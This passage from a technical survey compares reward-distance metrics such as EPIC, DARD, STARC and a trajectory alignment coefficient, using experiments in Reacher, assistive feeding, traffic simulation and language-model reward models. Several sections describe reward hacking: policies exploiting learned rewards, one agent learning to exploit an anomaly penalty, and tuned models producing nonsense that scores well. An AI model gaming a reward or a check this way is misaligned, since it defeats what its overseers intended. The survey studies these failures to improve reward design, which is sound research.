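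| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.095 |
| Levelling, without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.800 | −0.044 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

Value-adjusted levelling, the only one of these canonicalizations that meets STARC's definition, did better than EPIC's for 40 of the 42 choices of norms. Skalse and colleagues call the improvement noticeable, while Nyanhongo and colleagues call it marginal.

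The main comparison, between correlations of 0.856 for levelling and 0.778 for EPIC, overstates the gap because it uses a version of EPIC that gives impossible transitions the same weight as possible ones. Users usually take their coverage from real transitions. The weighted version of EPIC is closer to that practice and has a correlation of 0.823. Levelling's advantage over it is small, at about 0.03, but consistent.

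The choice of norms matters about as much as the canonicalization. DARD's canonicalization reaches a correlation of 0.861 with L1 normalization and a weighted L1 distance, slightly above levelling with the L2 norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from levelling without the average over next states, which isn't a STARC metric. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighted norm has a similar effect to that average, because it removes impossible transitions and reduces the influence of unlikely ones.

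EPIC's lowest correlation, 0.052, comes from a strange combination of norms, dividing the rewards by a weighted maximum and then taking an unweighted maximum of their differences. The weighted maximum ignores impossible transitions, but these make up about five sixths of all transitions, so the largest difference will usually be on one of them. Levelling is safer here because it gives a transition the same value whatever the next state is. With the same two norms, its correlation is 0.816.

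DARD barely improves on EPIC because the experiment leaves out the problem that DARD solves, which is reward models extrapolating to impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues specified every reward in a table, including those on impossible transitions. They also applied shaping to all transitions, so both canonicalizations removed it exactly. EPIC's averages included rewards on impossible transitions, but each average covered 128 independent random numbers, which mostly cancelled out.

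The same design favours levelling. When every next state has its own random reward, much of the reward's variation is luck that the agent can't control, and levelling averages it out. Levelling's advantage may be smaller for the many real rewards that change smoothly with the next state or don't depend on it at all. It may also be smaller in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state leads to only one next state, so there is nothing to average.

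Moving between rewards in equal steps also makes a fairly good correlation easy to get, because later steps tend to have both a larger distance and a larger regret. Even a distance with no canonicalization has a correlation of 0.618. The comparisons aren't independent, as they come from only 3,072 random pairs of rewards. A correlation over all environments doesn't show how often a distance would pick the best of several similar rewards in a single environment, which is the usual practical problem.

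### What an estimate is worth in a continuous environment

Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances in Reacher, the simulated arm task. They used levelling with the L2 norm and trained a neural network to predict a random policy's value function for each reward.

The table compares their estimates with the distances one would expect. It also shows the correlation between levelled rewards that each estimate implies, calculated as ρ = 1 − d²/2.

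| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus random shaping | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | small | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negated true reward | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are far off. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That can't be the whole explanation, since the estimate for the negated reward is too small.

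Errors in the value networks would explain both. Independent noise in each levelled reward would push every correlation towards zero and every distance towards 1.41. Levelling is vulnerable to such noise because it takes a small difference between large numbers. Skalse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the value function sums roughly 100 steps of reward, while the levelled reward is only the difference a single action makes.

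Errors of this size make the guarantee useless, because it limits regret to a constant times the exact distance, and only an estimate is available. The shaped reward's estimated distance is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with the constant of 3.4 from the two-room environment, this estimate would give a limit of 1.5 on range-normalized regret, which can't exceed 1 and is actually zero for this reward.

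The ranking may still be useful, but no theorem supports it. Two exact STARC metrics can rank the same rewards differently, as an earlier example showed, and estimation error makes the rankings less reliable. Ranking four very different rewards correctly is weak evidence, because a random order would be correct one time in 24. The estimated distances for the reward with a second target and the random reward differ by only 0.12, although the second target counts for a fifth as much as the first.

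A developer could calibrate the estimates by including shaped and negated copies of the true reward. In Reacher, the developer would have found a working range of 0.90 to 1.71 instead of 0 to 2. A candidate reward with an estimate near 0.90 would be indistinguishable from a perfect one. Calibration helps a developer choose between candidates, but it can't show that the best candidate is safe to optimize.

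### 128 random rewards in Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD's ranking on a wider range of rewards in their version of Reacher. They made 128 new rewards by randomly weighting the parts of the true reward. The weights ranged from 0 to 1 for the penalties on distance and large actions, and from −1 to 1 for the bonus for reaching the target. They then trained a policy on each new reward and scored that policy by the true reward.

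Policies trained on rewards with small DARD distances generally scored well, with both random and expert coverage. Wulfe and colleagues show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. Much of the pattern comes from the sign of the bonus. When it is negative, the arm learns to avoid the target, the return falls sharply, and the DARD distance is large. Checking the sign alone would therefore have separated most of the good rewards from the bad ones.

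In some exceptions, a reward had a small distance but produced a poor policy. These rewards tended to combine a weak penalty for being far from the target with a large bonus for reaching it, so the agent got little guidance before then. Judging from earlier experiments, Wulfe and colleagues expected these policies to do well with more training, which suggests that the poor results came from the optimizer rather than the distance.

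Other rewards had a large distance but produced good policies, which was a real limitation of the distance. These rewards had a large bonus and almost no penalty for large actions. An agent trained on one of them moves the arm quickly to the target, incurs the true penalty for a few steps, and then stays nearly still. Random coverage is full of large actions, so the missing penalty greatly increased the distance even though it barely reduced the agent's true return. With expert coverage, which consists mostly of small movements near the target, this mismatch disappeared.

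The experiment gives little evidence about DARD's advantage over simpler distances, because Wulfe and colleagues don't report those distances for these rewards. The rewards were all formulas with no shaping to remove, and none was a learned model that could give bad values on impossible transitions, so the plain Pearson distance might have done just as well.

### Rewards learned from preferences

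Tien and colleagues applied EPIC in a harder setting, where learned rewards looked good but failed badly. They trained reward models on pairs of recorded runs, labeling the run with the higher true reward as better. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly. The last two columns show how often the trained policies completed the task.

| Task | Accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
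|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so poor optimization did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions rather than a smaller distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

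Tien and colleagues then varied the reward models and measured their EPIC distance to the true reward using two coverage distributions. One came from the reward-learning data, which mixed expert and random actions, and the other from policies trained on the learned rewards.

| Reward model | EPIC, reward-learning data | EPIC, trained policies' data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without noise | 0.165 | 0.130 |
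| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All relevant features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some relevant features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

Noisy labels led to much worse policies, but with coverage from the reward-learning data, the noisy reward was closer to the true reward than the reward learned from clean labels was. With coverage from the trained policies, it was farther away. The order of the two networks reversed in the same way. For noisy labels, the differences are only about 0.03, averaged over three seeds, so some of that reversal could be chance.

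EPIC did rank the last pair correctly with both kinds of coverage. When the reward model's inputs included all the relevant features of the feeding task, the policy trained on it succeeded 97% of the time. When the inputs left out the food's location, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. This second model couldn't match the true reward even on its own training data, so the fault could be detected from that data.

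These results are a purer test of coverage than most, because the reward models take only a state and an action as input and so can't give strange values for impossible next states. Tien and colleagues suggest trying DARD instead of EPIC, but this probably wouldn't help much, because DARD was built to fix the problem of impossible next states, which doesn't arise here.

Careless sampling probably doesn't explain the failure either. The data mixed expert and random actions, as did the coverage distribution that exposed the flaw in the Mirage reward in PointMaze. But in the feeding task, the mixture left out the states behind the patient's head, so neither the accuracy nor the EPIC distance on that data could show how the reward would behave in those states.

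### When optimization breaks the correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this failure. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, for example, the true reward is minus the total commute time and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people do, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximize average speed lowers the true return. They found the same pattern in pandemic control, blood glucose regulation and the training of a language model from human feedback.

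This definition uses the correlation from the Pearson distance, with the base policy supplying the coverage distribution and no canonicalization of the rewards. The experiments are therefore further evidence that a small distance on one policy's data does little to predict how a policy that optimizes the reward will perform.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation more modestly, to decide how far an optimized policy may safely move from the base policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and ρ is their correlation, then the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward on the base policy's data.

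An optimizer may raise the proxy by raising only the remainder. How much it can do so depends on the χ² divergence, the average squared relative difference between the two policies' visit frequencies. A new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

In the two-room example, suppose the base policy goes right 1% of the time and the proxy is the faulty reward that gives 3 for staying in Right. The proxy's correlation with the go-left reward is then 0.98. Always going right raises the proxy by about 8 standard deviations, but the subtracted term is about 18 because the base policy so rarely stays in Right. Under the formula, the true reward can fall by up to about 10 standard deviations, and the actual fall is almost exactly that large.

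Always going left raises the proxy by only 0.10 standard deviations, but the subtracted term is 0.03, so a gain is certain. An agent that maximizes the proxy minus this term would prefer going left, even though the reward is faulty.

A guarantee of this kind requires accurate estimates of the correlation and of how far the policy has moved, but the proxy can be wrong in places. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, penalizing differences in the states and actions visited improved the true return in every environment.

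Tien and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They trained a second network to detect departures from the reward-learning data and penalized the agent for them, but the agent learned to exploit the penalty and did even worse. The formula doesn't protect against an agent that exploits errors in the estimate of χ².

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

All the distances need a reference reward, which is often exactly what people don't have. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace it with human preferences. Their trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories, or recorded runs, agrees with a person's ranking:

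(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Three example runs in the two rooms all start in Left. The first always goes left, the second switches rooms at every step, and the third always goes right. The go-left reward ranks them in that order. The faulty reward moves the third run to the top and leaves the other two in order. The two rewards rank one pair of runs in the same order and two pairs in opposite orders, so the coefficient is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

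If the agent doesn't stay in Right in any of the runs, the coefficient is 1. Using people's rankings therefore removes the need for a true reward, but good coverage is still necessary.

Ranking single runs also ignores the size of rewards, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Changing the crash to −100 doesn't change their order. But a policy that crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4 with the crash at −50 and −1 with it at −100, so only the second reward ranks the policy below staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues also let people rank such mixtures of outcomes, which can reveal errors in the size of rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the coefficient to people's choices between pairs of single runs.

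Like EPIC, the coefficient does not change when a reward is scaled or shaped, but for shaping this holds only if all the runs start from the same distribution of states. Episode Return Correlation did not meet this condition in PointMass.

In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it. This is the only evidence here that such a measure helps people choose better rewards. However, the study compared using the coefficient with seeing the reward functions alone, so it doesn't show whether the coefficient works better than EPIC or a training run. It also used only one small task, which earlier research had found difficult for reward designers.

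### EPIC as a training objective

A distance needs to be more reliable when it is used as an objective to minimize. The search may then favor reward functions that the distance systematically places too close to the target, just as an agent seeks out states that a faulty reward overrates.

In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) used EPIC to choose a policy for a new task. Their agents first learned a large set of skills without any task. Each skill is a policy with its own reward, which comes from a network that scores how well a transition fits the skill. Adeniji and colleagues then chose the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance to the new task's reward, without running anything in the environment.

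On a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, the skill chosen by the best EPIC-based search method scored 95.9 before any further training. A skill chosen at random scored 16.7, the best of ten random skills tested in the environment scored 85.0, and a coarse grid search with test runs scored 97.3. On a block-pushing task, EPIC scored 80.2, compared with 72.1 to 75.4 for the methods that used test runs. On a light switch task, EPIC scored 182, compared with 208 for a method that used test runs.

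Results on longer tasks were less stable. In one task with a barrier, three ways of minimizing the EPIC distance gave scores of 43, 48 and 88, while choosing by test runs gave 65. Much of the variation came from the search, since all three minimized the same distance. Each method had only three seeds.

These are good results for EPIC, especially since Adeniji and colleagues sampled states uniformly from the workspace and therefore compared rewards on many impossible transitions. But the task was easier than judging an arbitrary learned reward. Each skill already had a policy trained on its reward, so no new optimization could lead the agent into states where that reward was wrong. The method also only had to rank the skills well, so the network's errors mattered only if they changed which skill came first.

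The experiment can't show which part of EPIC helped. In a separate comparison, choosing skills by EPIC distance scored 21.0, compared with 8.7 for L1 distance and 7.9 for L2. Adeniji and colleagues didn't test the plain Pearson distance, so the effect of removing shaping can't be separated from the effect of using a correlation.

### Language-model reward models

Language-model developers commonly train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then tune the language model to score well on it. Nobody seems to have published a study applying EPIC, DARD or STARC to these reward models, though one may exist. The main obstacle to such a study is that there is usually no true reward function to compare the reward model with. Nyanhongo and colleagues treat benchmarks for language-model reward models, which test abilities such as safety and reasoning, as a separate line of work.

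Levelling would be simple for a reward model that scores only complete responses. Each prompt is a state, each response is an action, and the episode ends after one step, so levelling just subtracts the average score of a fixed model's responses to the same prompt. This step matters because choices between responses to one prompt can't be used to compare scores across prompts. Suppose one reward model scores a good and a bad response at 5 and 4 on one prompt and at 1 and 0 on another, while a second model gives 1 and 0 on the first prompt and 5 and 4 on the second. Their raw scores have a correlation of −0.88, but their levelled scores are identical.

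Coverage would remain a problem. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a reward model's scores correlated with the true reward on responses from the starting model, but the correlation broke down during tuning. Heavy optimization can produce nonsensical responses that still score well. A good result on the starting model's responses is therefore weak evidence about the tuned model, whether the measure is accuracy, correlation or a reward distance. Developers usually limit this problem by penalizing the tuned model when the probabilities it assigns to responses differ from the starting model's. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results with a χ² penalty, whose required strength depends on the initial correlation.
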